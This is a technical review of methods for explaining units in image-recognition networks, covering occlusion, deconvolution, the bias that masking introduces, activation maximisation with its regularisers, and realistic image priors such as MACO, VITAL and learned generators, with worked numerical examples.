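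This network's training data did not label the objects in the photographs. The number of units for each kind of object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for recognising a scene, and only at 0.54 with how often it appeared in the photographs. This fits the idea that training produces units for whatever helps with the task. However, the units' names come from the top 60 images, so the doubts that Gale and colleagues raised about "object detectors" also apply here.

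A small occluder can also miss a unit's dependence on a feature that is spread across the image. If a unit responds to fur anywhere on a dog, covering an 11 × 11 pixel patch leaves plenty of fur visible, and the activation may hardly change. A larger occluder would reveal this dependence but would blur the map.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) covered different parts of an image with a grey square and mapped how this changed both the activation of a channel and the score for the correct class. The two maps can differ. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to the text on the car, but the class score fell most when the square covered a wheel. In another photograph, the most active channel responded to people's faces, while the class score depended on a dog. A minimal image based on the class score would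 therefore have been a poor guide to what these channels respond to.

### Sending one activation backwards

Occlusion takes thousands of runs per image. Deconvolution, the method for which Zeiler and Fergus are better known, takes one run forwards and one backwards, and produces a picture instead of a map. To explain one activation, they set all the others in the layer to zero and send the remaining value back towards the pixels, one layer at a time. At each layer, the value goes through up to three steps:

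- **Unpooling** puts it back where the maximum was. The program recorded these positions, called switches, on the way forwards.
- **Rectification** replaces negative values with zero.
- **Filtering** uses the layer's own filter in reverse. The reversed version, or transposed filter, multiplies a single value by each of the weights and adds the results to the corresponding inputs.

For example, an image might be a row of four pixels, (0, 3, 1, 0), and a filter might have the weights (1, −1), so that it subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the right. The filter gives (−3, 2, 1), and rectification turns this into (0, 2, 1). Pooling keeps the maximum, 2, and the switch records that it came from the second position. On the way back to the pixels, unpooling gives (0, 2, 0), rectification leaves this unchanged, and the transposed filter produces (0, 2, −2, 0). The result is a bright pixel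 followed by a dark one. This pattern comes from the filter's weights, and the switch places it where the image falls most steeply from bright to dark.

Zeiler and Fergus made deconvolved pictures for the nine strongest activations of each channel they showed, and printed them next to the matching image patches. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the deconvolved pictures emphasised the grass in the background. If the channel did respond to grass, deconvolution solved the problem of features that occur together in this case, because a viewer who saw only the patches would naturally look at the objects in front of the grass.

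According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the backward passes of deconvolution and the gradient are equivalent except at the rectification step. There, the gradient keeps a value if the corresponding sum was positive in the forward pass, whereas deconvolution keeps it if the value being passed back is positive. This small difference makes deconvolution's pictures look much more like the original photograph, which turned out to be a reason to distrust them.

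### Does the picture depend on the unit?

In the four-pixel example, starting the backward pass from a random 5 instead of the true 2 would give (0, 5, −5, 0), which is the same edge with more contrast. A real network has many channels, and each unit has its own weights, so the choice of unit could matter much more. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tested this in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the switches, and ran deconvolution three times, starting from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The three pictures barely differed, especially when the backward pass started from a deep layer.

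Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the pictures depend mainly on the information recorded during the forward pass, which is the same for every unit. Even the position of the visible part was not very informative, since it mostly followed from the unit's receptive field. They made these comparisons by eye and couldn't obtain the modified AlexNet that Zeiler and Fergus had used. They also ran a quantitative test, using the pictures to guide the outlining of the main object in 4,276 photographs. Deconvolution through AlexNet reached an average IoU of 48.3%, hardly better than the 46.3% for a blob that was the same for every photograph. The plain gradient reached 57.1%.

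Earlier evidence also suggests that the structure in a deconvolved picture comes from the switches. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), deconvolution through a network with max pooling reproduced many of the edges in the input image. With average pooling, which has no maximum to record, the picture had no discernible structure.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why this happens. They analysed networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Deconvolution through such a network gives random noise if there is no pooling, but partly recovers the input image if there is max pooling. This is because a maximum usually comes from a filter that at least slightly matches the image at that spot, and the sum of many filters that each slightly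 match a patch looks like the patch. The result hardly depends on which unit the backward pass starts from. When they showed a trained VGG-16 a tabby cat, the deconvolved image stayed almost the same whichever class score they started from.

The two studies agree about deconvolution but disagree about the plain gradient, which changed a great deal with the class in Nie and colleagues' experiment and little in Mahendran and Vedaldi's. Guided backpropagation, a variant that *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced for networks without pooling, has the same problem as deconvolution. It combines both rectification rules, and Nie and colleagues showed that in a wide enough random network it recovers the input almost completely.

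Mahendran and Vedaldi's result is an objection to methods that send a signal backwards using information from the forward pass. Hadji and Wildes took it as a warning about dataset-centric visualisations in general, which seems too broad. An occlusion map comes from measuring the unit's own activation on altered images, so a different unit can give a different map.

Deconvolution still has some uses. The photographs are chosen by a ranking, so a row of deconvolved pictures gives some information about the unit, although much of it was already in the row of photographs. A deconvolved picture can also suggest which part of a photograph to test. Zeiler and Fergus reported, for three photographs, that a channel's activation fell sharply when the grey square covered the region shown in the deconvolved picture. They offered this as validation, but the evidence comes from the occlusion. For the grass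 channel, the test would be to cover the grass and then the objects in front of it, and see which makes the activation fall.

Other uses don't depend on the choice of unit. When Zeiler and Fergus deconvolved the second layer of AlexNet, they saw artefacts and traced them to the first layer, whose filters moved four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7, which removed the artefacts and improved classification accuracy. They were asking how much of the image gets through to a layer, and pictures dominated by the switches can help to answer that.

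### What removal adds to the image

Occlusion and minimal images avoid the random-noise objection, but the altered photograph is no longer a real one. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so the researcher has to replace the removed pixels with something, and a grey square adds four straight edges and four corners. If the activation falls, the cause may be the loss of the original pixels or the presence of the replacement.

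To measure how serious this is, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions became concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the photograph. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

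The fill colour also affects the result. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, a method that scores regions of an image by covering and uncovering them, with eight different fill colours. The regions it ranked as most important for ResNet-50 agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

These experiments measured the predicted class, not the activity of single units. But the network computes class scores from its units' activity, so at least some units must have responded to the black squares. For example, a unit that detects grids could become more active as black squares replace more of the photograph.

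Minimal images are probably more exposed to this problem than occlusion maps. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report that the distortion depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. An 11 × 11 occluder covers about 0.2% of a 227 × 227 image, whereas a minimal image may have lost most of its segments. A sliding occluder also provides its own comparison. The same patch visits every position, so an effect that it has everywhere can't explain why the activation falls in one place. (Zhou and colleagues did take some care with their minimal images. They edited the differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique from computer graphics that usually avoids a hard border.)

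Sridhar and colleagues trained a vision transformer to recognise brain tumours in scans. It correctly classified one complete scan as "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Over many scans, masking shifted the predictions towards "healthy" even when it spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. A map based on these predictions could easily mark healthy tissue as evidence of a tumour.

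There are several remedies, each with a drawback:

- **Retraining** the network on images with missing patches made ResNet-50 much more stable in the experiments of Jain and colleagues. But the researcher then explains a different network from the original one.
- **Leaving patches out** is possible in a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes each as a separate item, or token. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer mostly kept its original prediction even when they dropped a large share of the tokens, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples. The transformer of Sridhar and colleagues failed because they had painted the patches black instead. Convolutional networks don't have this option.
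- **Inpainting** fills the hole with plausible content from a second network. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it because masked and blurred images are unrealistic. But the second network may put back what the researcher took out. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), it redrew three rose hips from traces left at the border of the hole, and only a wider hole got rid of them.
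- **Correcting the output** is the proposal of Sridhar and colleagues. They fit a simple linear formula that turns the class scores for a masked image back into the prediction for the complete one. This often reduced the distortion more than retraining or changing the transformer did. But the target is the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, so the correction might also hide some real effects of removal. It also applies to class scores, and an explanation of a unit in the middle of the network would need a different correction.

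The simplest method is still in use. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), for instance, finds the part of an image that matters for a concept by blacking out one square of a grid at a time and choosing the square that lowers the concept's score most when covered.

### Units that respond to something missing

Removing parts of a picture, even perfectly, can only reveal the importance of things that are in it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units whose activation rises when something is absent. A unit for the class "Irish setter" may add evidence for a setter's snout and feet and subtract evidence for the snouts of other breeds. The pictures that activate it most contain no such snouts, so occluding parts of them cannot reveal that those snouts lower its activation.

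Hesse and colleagues suggest computing the explanation for the same unit on pictures from other classes, where the suppressing feature appears. They demonstrated this on a small hand-built network with a unit that responds to rightward movement unless there is also leftward movement. The most activating patches and a standard explanation of them showed only the rightward movement, while inputs with movement in both directions revealed the suppression.

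The same idea should work with an occluder. Suppose that in a picture of a spaniel, the coat adds 4 to the setter unit's activation and the snout subtracts 3, for a total of 1. Covering the snout would raise the activation to 4. If the cover were a black patch, the rise might be due to the missing snout or to the unit responding to something black. Hesse and colleagues point out that black pixels can have a meaning of their own in natural images.

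## How is an input generated from the network alone?

Activation maximisation starts from an image that shows nothing and adds whatever raises the unit's activation, whereas occlusion and minimal images remove parts of a real picture. If every dog in a dataset has both fur and eyes but a unit responds only to fur, following the gradient adds fur but not eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give this as a main reason to generate images instead of finding them in a dataset. But following the gradient also produces a lot of noise, and much of the research since 2009 has been about preventing this.

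### Climbing from random pixels

Erhan and colleagues started each search from random pixels with values between 0 and 1. At every step, they ran the network forwards and then backwards to get the gradient, multiplied the gradient by a small number called the learning rate, and added the result to the image. They then rescaled the image to its fixed length.

Erhan and colleagues tried this method on two kinds of small network trained without labels, using handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 × 12 pixels. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit. Most of the runs ended in roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation. They had expected more variety, because the activation of a unit in the third layer could easily have many separate peaks. Some patterns from the digit networks looked like distorted digits, and some from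 the natural images looked like corners. They also fed each pattern back into the network and recorded the other units, and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the units they came from.

The agreement between runs disappeared when they moved to patches of 20 × 20 pixels. They suspected the method had worked only because the smaller images were simple. A 20 × 20 patch has 400 numbers, and an input to AlexNet has nearly 400 times as many.

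### One neuron, a whole channel or a class

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were by their own account the first to apply the method to classifiers trained on ImageNet. Because such a network has labelled outputs, they knew in advance which unit stood for which class. They maximised

S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S(x) is the score of the class, ‖x‖ is the length of the image, and λ sets how heavily length counts against it. They started from an image of zeros instead of noise. The network received every photograph with the average training image subtracted, so zeros stood for that average, and they added it back at the end. The results were faintly recognisable and often showed several aspects of a class at once.

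A classifier turns its scores into probabilities, so one could maximise the probability of a class instead of its score. Suppose that "gorilla" has a score of 5 and its only rival a score of 4. The probability of "gorilla" is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴), or 73%. Lowering the rival's score to 0 raises this to 99% without making the image any more like a gorilla. Simonyan and colleagues used the scores for this reason, and reported that images made from probabilities were less clear. Olah and colleagues found the same but were less sure why. They thought the conversion to probabilities might simply make the search harder.

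Inside the network, one can maximise the activation of a single neuron, which has a fixed position, or of a whole channel. The image for a neuron shows a pattern only within that neuron's receptive field. The objective for a channel is usually the sum or average of its activations over all positions, so repeating the pattern across the image increases it. A channel in conv5, with its 13 × 13 grid, can respond to the pattern at up to 169 positions. An image full of small dog faces is therefore not evidence that the channel responds to packs of dogs. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images. They also list an objective for a whole layer, the sum of its squared activations, which produces DeepDream images.

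### Why the plain version ends in noise

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) defines activation maximisation in its simplest form, which puts no limit on the image. This explains the extreme pixel values in the generated images. Their motifs repeat partly because the convolutional filters are the same at every position.

Noise is harder to explain, but part of the answer is that the gradient changes all the pixels at once. Suppose that changing one colour value by one grey level changes the activation by 0.001. Changing all 154,587 values by one level, each in whichever direction raises the activation, would raise it by about 155, and the picture would look the same. This assumes that the separate effects add up. Yosinski and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that they roughly do in trained networks, for small changes to the input.

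In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi used gradient ascent to raise the "monarch butterfly" score of a ladybird photograph, with a penalty for abrupt changes. No pixel value could change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 30 steps, a ResNet50V2 classified the picture as a monarch butterfly, though a person would still see a ladybird. Because an image can score highly for "butterfly" without looking like one, searching for a high score may never produce a recognizable butterfly.

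This still doesn't explain why the noise consists of fine patterns. Yosinski and colleagues offer an explanation they call tentative. The first layer of their network contains edge filters of different spatial frequencies. Low-frequency filters respond to broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency filters respond to fine stripes. On real photographs, the five lowest-frequency filters had an average activation of 90, while the five highest-frequency filters averaged 5.4. A large difference is expected because photographs generally contain more coarse structure than fine structure.

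A unit in the second layer might use one filter of each kind. For both to contribute equally on real photographs, the weight on the fine filter has to be about 17 times as large as the weight on the coarse one. With weights of 0.06 for the coarse filter and 1 for the fine one, the contributions are 90 × 0.06 = 5.4 and 5.4 × 1 = 5.4. If a small change to the image raises each filter's activation by 1, the unit's activation rises by 0.06 through the coarse filter and by 1 through the fine one. The gradient is therefore larger for fine stripes, even though both filters contribute equally on real photographs.

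The activations come from ImageNet's validation images and four separately trained networks, so that part of the argument is solid. The part about the weights, which shape the gradient, is an inference, because Yosinski and colleagues reported no measurement of them.

Olah and colleagues point to a different cause, the layers that skip positions. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two neighbouring placements of the filter and the others under only one. The gradient passed back to the pixels is then alternately larger and smaller, which creates a checkerboard. Pooling has a similar effect. The two explanations are compatible, and AlexNet has both features. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the patterns. They add that a very long search tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but the fine patterns still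 dominate the image.

### Four corrections between the steps

The remedy of Yosinski and colleagues is to correct the image after every step. In their update rule, η is the learning rate, ∂a/∂x is the gradient, and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

For the toy unit with a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. With η = 0.1 and no correction, each step adds (0.3, 0.4), and the input grows without limit. If r multiplies the input by 0.9 after each gradient step, then starting from (0, 0), the first step gives (0.27, 0.36) and the second about (0.51, 0.68). The values level off at (2.7, 3.6), where the correction removes as much as the gradient adds. The ratio is 3 to 4, as it was with a penalty. Corrections are more general than penalties, however, because r can be an operation that matches no penalty.

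They used four corrections:

- Decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, as in the toy case. This stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image.
- Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine patterns. It is slow, so they blurred only every few steps. Several narrow blurs have about the same effect as one wide blur.
- Clipping by norm sets the faintest pixels to zero. Without it, the whole background fills up, because nearly every pixel has some small effect on the activation.
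- Clipping by contribution sets to zero the pixels that matter least to the activation, whether they are bright or faint.

Setting a single pixel to zero and measuring the change in activation would give that pixel's exact contribution, but doing this for every pixel would take 51,529 forward passes for a single correction. Yosinski and colleagues instead multiplied each value by its gradient, added up the three colours and ignored the sign. Clipping by contribution can remove pixels in a different order from clipping by norm. Suppose that in a grey image, pixel A has a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1, so it contributes 0.05, and pixel B has a value of 0.1 and a gradient of 2, so it contributes 0.2. Clipping by norm removes B before A because B has the smaller value, while clipping by contribution removes A before B.

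### Settings chosen by eye

Applying any of these corrections too strongly can ruin the image. With strong decay, for example, the search fails altogether. To find settings that worked together, Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations and picked by eye four combinations that gave different styles of recognisable image.

| Combination | Decay per step | Blur (width, how often) | Clipped by norm | Clipped by contribution |
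|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 pixels, every 4 steps | 50% | none |
| 2 | 30% | none | 20% | none |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1 pixel, every 4 steps | none | none |
| 4 | none | 0.5 pixels, every 4 steps | none | 90% |

None of the four combinations uses all the corrections. The third, which they considered the best single choice, does little more than blur the image. For the class "gorilla", the first combination produces a few important regions, the second produces fine patterns and the third produces broad, smooth shapes. All these images come from the same unit.

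The researcher's choices thus largely determine how fine or smooth a generated image looks, so its fineness or smoothness tells us little about the unit. The image for a unit that responds to fine stripes could be blank or blurred under the third combination. Choosing combinations because their images are recognisable also makes the method look better than it is. If 296 combinations gave less convincing images, we cannot conclude from the other four that the network represents gorillas much as we do.

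This objection is limited because Yosinski and colleagues used the third combination for most of the other classes they printed and for units throughout the network. A blur doesn't contain the shape of a gorilla or a beetle, so differences between units under the same settings must come from the network or from the random start. They also published one image for every channel in the five convolutional layers, which readers can check. But the pictures in the main text are hand-picked, and they report no test with other viewers to support their impression that one can nearly always guess the class from a set of images.

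### Random shifts and a different set of coordinates

Olah and colleagues used the same search but changed how it treats fine patterns. Before each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels in a random direction, resized it by up to 5% either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The image therefore had to activate the unit in many slightly different versions.

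Stripes one pixel wide show why this works. At one position, the gradient may push a row of pixels toward light, dark, light, dark. If the image moves by one pixel before the next step, the gradient pushes the same pixels toward dark, light, dark, light, and the two steps cancel. A shape 100 pixels wide hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so the steps that build it add up.

The second change is that the search adjusts the strengths of waves instead of the values of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, which range from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes and together form the Fourier basis. Suppose that the activation rises by 1 for each unit of a coarse wave's strength A and by 2 for each unit of a fine wave's strength B. Ordinary gradient ascent then increases B twice as fast as A.

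In photographs, the coarse wave might typically be ten times as strong as the fine one, so we can write A = 10u and B = v, and search over u and v. Raising u by 1 raises A by 10, so the gradient is now 10 for u and 2 for v. A step with learning rate η raises u by 10η, which raises A by 100η, but it raises B by only 2η. The coarse wave now grows 50 times as fast as the fine one. This change comes entirely from the rescaling, because rewriting the image as waves without rescaling them would not change the steps of plain gradient ascent.

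Olah and colleagues treated colours similarly. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the researchers measured these correlations in the training set and chose colour coordinates that are uncorrelated.

Blurring penalises sharp edges as well as noise. The new coordinates change the path of the search, which can affect which of the activation's many peaks it reaches, but they don't exclude any image or move the peaks. Olah and colleagues weren't sure whether this only speeds up the search or also restrains it. Images kept improving with more steps, which suggests that an ordinary search is just very slow. But the new coordinates reduced the fine patterns even with every other correction switched off. The researchers found the pictures much better, but said that a fair comparison was difficult because each version needs its own settings.

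### Several images for one unit

Zhou and colleagues describe activation maximisation with a regulariser as "mode-seeking", meaning that it finds a peak in the unit's activation but reveals little about the range of other inputs that activate the unit. Different random starts help only if they lead to different peaks.

Olah and colleagues generate several images together and add a diversity term to the objective, which rewards differences between the images. To compare two images, they measure how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places, by multiplying the two activations at each position and adding up the products. The resulting table for each image, called a Gram matrix, describes the textures in the image but not where they are. The diversity term falls when two images have similar tables, so moving the same dog's head to another corner does not increase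 the term.

In one example, a single generated image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Real examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Images generated for another unit showed several kinds of ball. Those for a third showed cats, foxes and cars, so this third unit seems to be polysemantic.

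Olah and colleagues warn that pushing the generated images to differ can also add unrelated details, such as eyes. The method also doesn't sort the results into natural groups, such as footballs in one image and tennis balls in another. As in the fur example, a sensible response is to treat the generated images as a prediction and look for real images that confirm or contradict it.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, use a similar search to find a batch of images that all activate a unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. Whatever varies across the batch has little effect on the unit's activation.

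One can also maximise two units at once. When Olah and colleagues maximised a unit for black and white together with a unit for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. A dataset might not contain a photograph that combines the two.

### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoder features

The method has changed little since 2017, and newer work mostly applies it to other networks and other kinds of unit. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, follows Olah and colleagues and generates eight images per filter to examine a network that counts bacterial colonies.

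Zhu and Cangelosi used the same procedure for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They started from random wave strengths and took 1,000 steps, applying random transformations between steps. Each token in a transformer carries a list of numbers of the same length. A transformer has no channels in the usual sense, so they combined the numbers at one position in the list across all tokens and treated the result as a channel.

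All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The smallest network, MobileNet, tended to repeat an object many times. The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger models give more abstract images and that the search becomes harder as models grow. However, they can't separate the effect of size from that of design, since the only transformer was also the largest network, with about 86 million weights against 26 million for the next largest. They also judged the images by eye.

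They credit the Fourier basis with suppressing noise. But their printed algorithm doesn't rescale the waves, and without rescaling, the basis doesn't suppress noise under plain gradient ascent. The random transformations may account for more of the noise reduction.

A sparse autoencoder feature is as easy to maximise as a neuron, because the autoencoder's first half is one more layer that the gradient can pass through. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an autoencoder on the 512 activations just before the final layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. He then maximised single features, with penalties on the image's length as a vector and on its total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty discourages fine stripes.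 He also randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image.

For one feature, the noise first turned into circles and then into objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls. Flovik had picked this feature because it was the dominant one for photographs of golf balls, so the generated image only confirmed a label he already had from the data. He showed top-activating photographs for the "Tower Feature", his name for a feature shared by churches and old petrol pumps, and used heat maps on real images for his vision transformer.

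Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, used generated images to compare networks. They trained one autoencoder on three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier), so that each feature is meant to stand for the same concept in all three. They then generated one image per model for the same feature. The examples include curves, the haunches of animals and faces in a crowd. Any differences between the three images suggest how the models treat the concept differently. The regulariser they used is based partly on the structure of natural images.

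Biologists have begun to use the method on images unlike ordinary photographs. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) generates cell images of 128 × 128 pixels for sparse autoencoder features and shows each colour channel separately. It also shows the 20 real images that most activate each feature. The real images are an especially useful check here because few readers would notice if a generated cell looked wrong.

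### What ranking and generating cost

Ranking images by activation requires one forward pass per image, which gives the activation of every unit in the network. A set of 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, therefore requires 50,000 forward passes, whether the images are ranked for one unit or ten thousand.

Generating an image takes a forward and a backward pass at every step, and the result explains only one unit. If each unit gets one image made in 500 steps, and a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, each unit takes the equivalent of 500 × 3 = 1,500 forward passes. Ranking takes 50,000 forward passes for any number of units, so generating takes less compute for up to 33 units and more beyond that. For the 256 channels of conv5, generating takes the equivalent of 384,000 forward passes, nearly eight times as much compute as ranking.

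The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table uses the same compute estimate for the backward pass. Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 steps, and Olah and colleagues used 2,560. ImageNet's full training set has about 1.3 million images.

| Steps per image | Images per unit | Forward passes per unit | Break-even, 50,000 images | Break-even, 1.3 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,500 | 33 units | 867 units |
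| 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 17 units | 433 units |
| 2,560 | 1 | 7,680 | 7 units | 169 units |
| 2,560 | 4 | 30,720 | 2 units | 42 units |

The estimate probably assumes too much compute for the backward pass. A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, but that applies to training, where the backward pass also computes how to change the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, so a backward pass may take little more compute than a forward one. The first case would then need the equivalent of 1,000 forward passes per unit, and the break-even point would move from 33 units to 50.

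Ranking dataset examples is clearly better for surveying a whole network, and its advantage grows with the number of units. Generating one image for each feature of a sparse autoencoder with 10,000 features would take 15 million forward passes, even at 500 steps per image. If the researcher keeps the activations from the first ranking run, ranking by a new direction in the same layer needs no further passes. Generating images makes more sense for a handful of units, or when the only suitable dataset is very large.

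For small networks, neither method needs much computation. Flovik ran all his experiments on a single workstation and notes that a modern laptop with a graphics processor would be enough. The time people spend choosing settings may matter more. If Yosinski and colleagues had needed just one image of 500 steps for each of their 300 combinations, the trial would have taken as much computation as 450,000 forward passes, nine times as much as ranking the 50,000 images, and someone still had to look at the results. The trial doesn't need to be repeated as long as the same settings suit other units and networks.

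Generating an input requires choosing a learning rate, a stopping rule, an objective and several corrections, and a poor choice can produce noise or an empty image. Ranking existing examples also involves choices, such as which dataset to use and how many examples to keep, but the results are real pictures even when those choices are poor. Generation also needs a gradient, which a researcher usually can't get from a network that is available only through an online service.

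Generating an input works even when the training data are private or lost. Most versions still need a few summary statistics from the data, such as the average length of the image vectors or the correlations between colours. Someone with only the weights would have to guess these statistics or take them from similar images.

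## Is a generated image still drawn from the network alone once it is made realistic?

A realistic generated image depends on more than the network it is supposed to explain. Making an image look natural requires an image prior, an assumption about what realistic images look like. Blurs and random shifts are simple, hand-written priors. Newer methods derive the prior from real images, using anything from a table of averages to a second network trained on a dataset.

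An image generated with a weak prior may be unreadable. A strong prior makes it easy to read, but some details in the image may then come from the prior and have no effect on the unit. The table lists the main methods, roughly in order of how much real data they use.

| Method | Real data it uses | Chosen for the unit? |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | Average frequency spectrum of a dataset | No |
| Multifaceted visualisation | Averages of similar images, as starting points | Yes |
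| VITAL | Activations of reference images | Yes |
| Learned generator | A network trained on ImageNet | No |
| Diffusion model | A network trained on a large image collection | No |

If the data used to make an image realistic is chosen for the unit, the generated image can miss whatever a ranking of real images misses. General data avoids this problem, but it can add details only because they tend to occur together in photographs.

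### One spectrum for every unit

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) first found that the wave-based method of Olah and colleagues failed on a vision transformer, producing images with far more fine detail than photographs have. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG, and suspect that favouring coarse waves no longer works when a network is too deep.

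Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, fixes each magnitude at its average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases. If r stands for the fixed magnitudes, φ for the phases, and F⁻¹ for the operation that adds up the waves to make an image, the search is:

φ* = arg max a(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))), over all phases φ

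The method fixes the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly from the phases. It also crops the image at random and adds noise before each step of the search.

Suppose an image consists of a coarse wave of magnitude 10 and a fine wave of magnitude 1. The search can slide either wave sideways, but it can't strengthen the fine wave, however much the unit responds to it. It also can't remove the coarse wave, even if the unit doesn't respond to it. A MACO image may contain material that has nothing to do with the unit, so Fel and colleagues fade out the areas where the gradient stayed small during the search. But the magnitudes are the same for every unit, so they can't explain why the images for two units differ.

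Fel and colleagues generated 500 class images for each of three networks and showed them to six other classifiers. When the images came from a ResNet, these classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of those made with MACO and 20% to 64% of those made with the older method. This shows that the MACO images resemble their classes. It is weaker evidence of what this particular network responds to, since other classifiers would probably not recognise a peculiarity of one network. In a study with 174 participants, MACO images also helped people predict a unit's response better than images from the older method did.

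Making an image more realistic can lower its class score. When Fel and colleagues left out the random crops and the noise, the class score in one transformer rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images were further from real photographs of the class. They also note that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a misleading cue that the network has learned. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a real photograph. With MACO's constraint, which keeps the magnitudes of that photograph, the results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than with adjustable magnitudes, which suggests that the constraint was too strict for this use.

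### Starting from real images, or matching them

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed multifaceted feature visualisation in 2016 to find a unit's different meanings, which MACO doesn't look for. The method groups similar real images, averages each group, and runs gradient ascent from each average. For a unit like conv5₂, the average of some dog photographs and the average of some flower photographs could lead to different peaks.

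The network determines how the image changes during the search, but the peaks the search is likely to reach depend on the data. The final image may also keep parts of the averaged photograph that the unit ignores, such as a green background, because the gradient there is zero.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, use real images throughout the search and don't maximise the unit's activation. They choose reference images, which are random photographs of the class for a class unit and the top-activating patches for a unit inside the network. They then change the generated image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the reference images.

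The method compares two distributions by sorting each channel's activations. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its sorted activations are 0, 0, 1 and 5 for the reference images. An image that repeats one motif everywhere might give 5, 5, 5 and 5. The average squared difference between the two sorted lists is (25 + 25 + 16 + 0)/4 = 16.5, so the search moves away from repetition. For units inside the network, each activation is also weighted by its estimated relevance to the unit. Otherwise, the image for a unit that responds to beaks might include grass because many birds stand on it.

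In tests on a ResNet-50, the network put 99.9% of VITAL's class images and 29.4% of MACO's in the intended class. CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. The low figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues. The two teams used different ResNets and settings, and each obtained the best results with its own method.

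Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well the images for inner units matched real patches that strongly activate those units. VITAL scored higher than MACO, but the test is partly circular because VITAL makes its images from such patches. If the patches all show dogs but the unit also responds to flowers, nothing in them would lead VITAL to generate a flower.

### Searching the codes of a learned generator

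A learned generator G is a network that turns a list of numbers, the code z, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, search over codes instead of pixels:

z* = arg max [a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖], over all codes z

Both networks stay fixed. At each step, the gradient passes back from the unit to the pixels and then through the generator to the code. The search is limited to images the generator can produce.

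Their generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. They also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs, which greatly improved the images. A 2017 follow-up, *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used an autoencoder to learn which codes are plausible.

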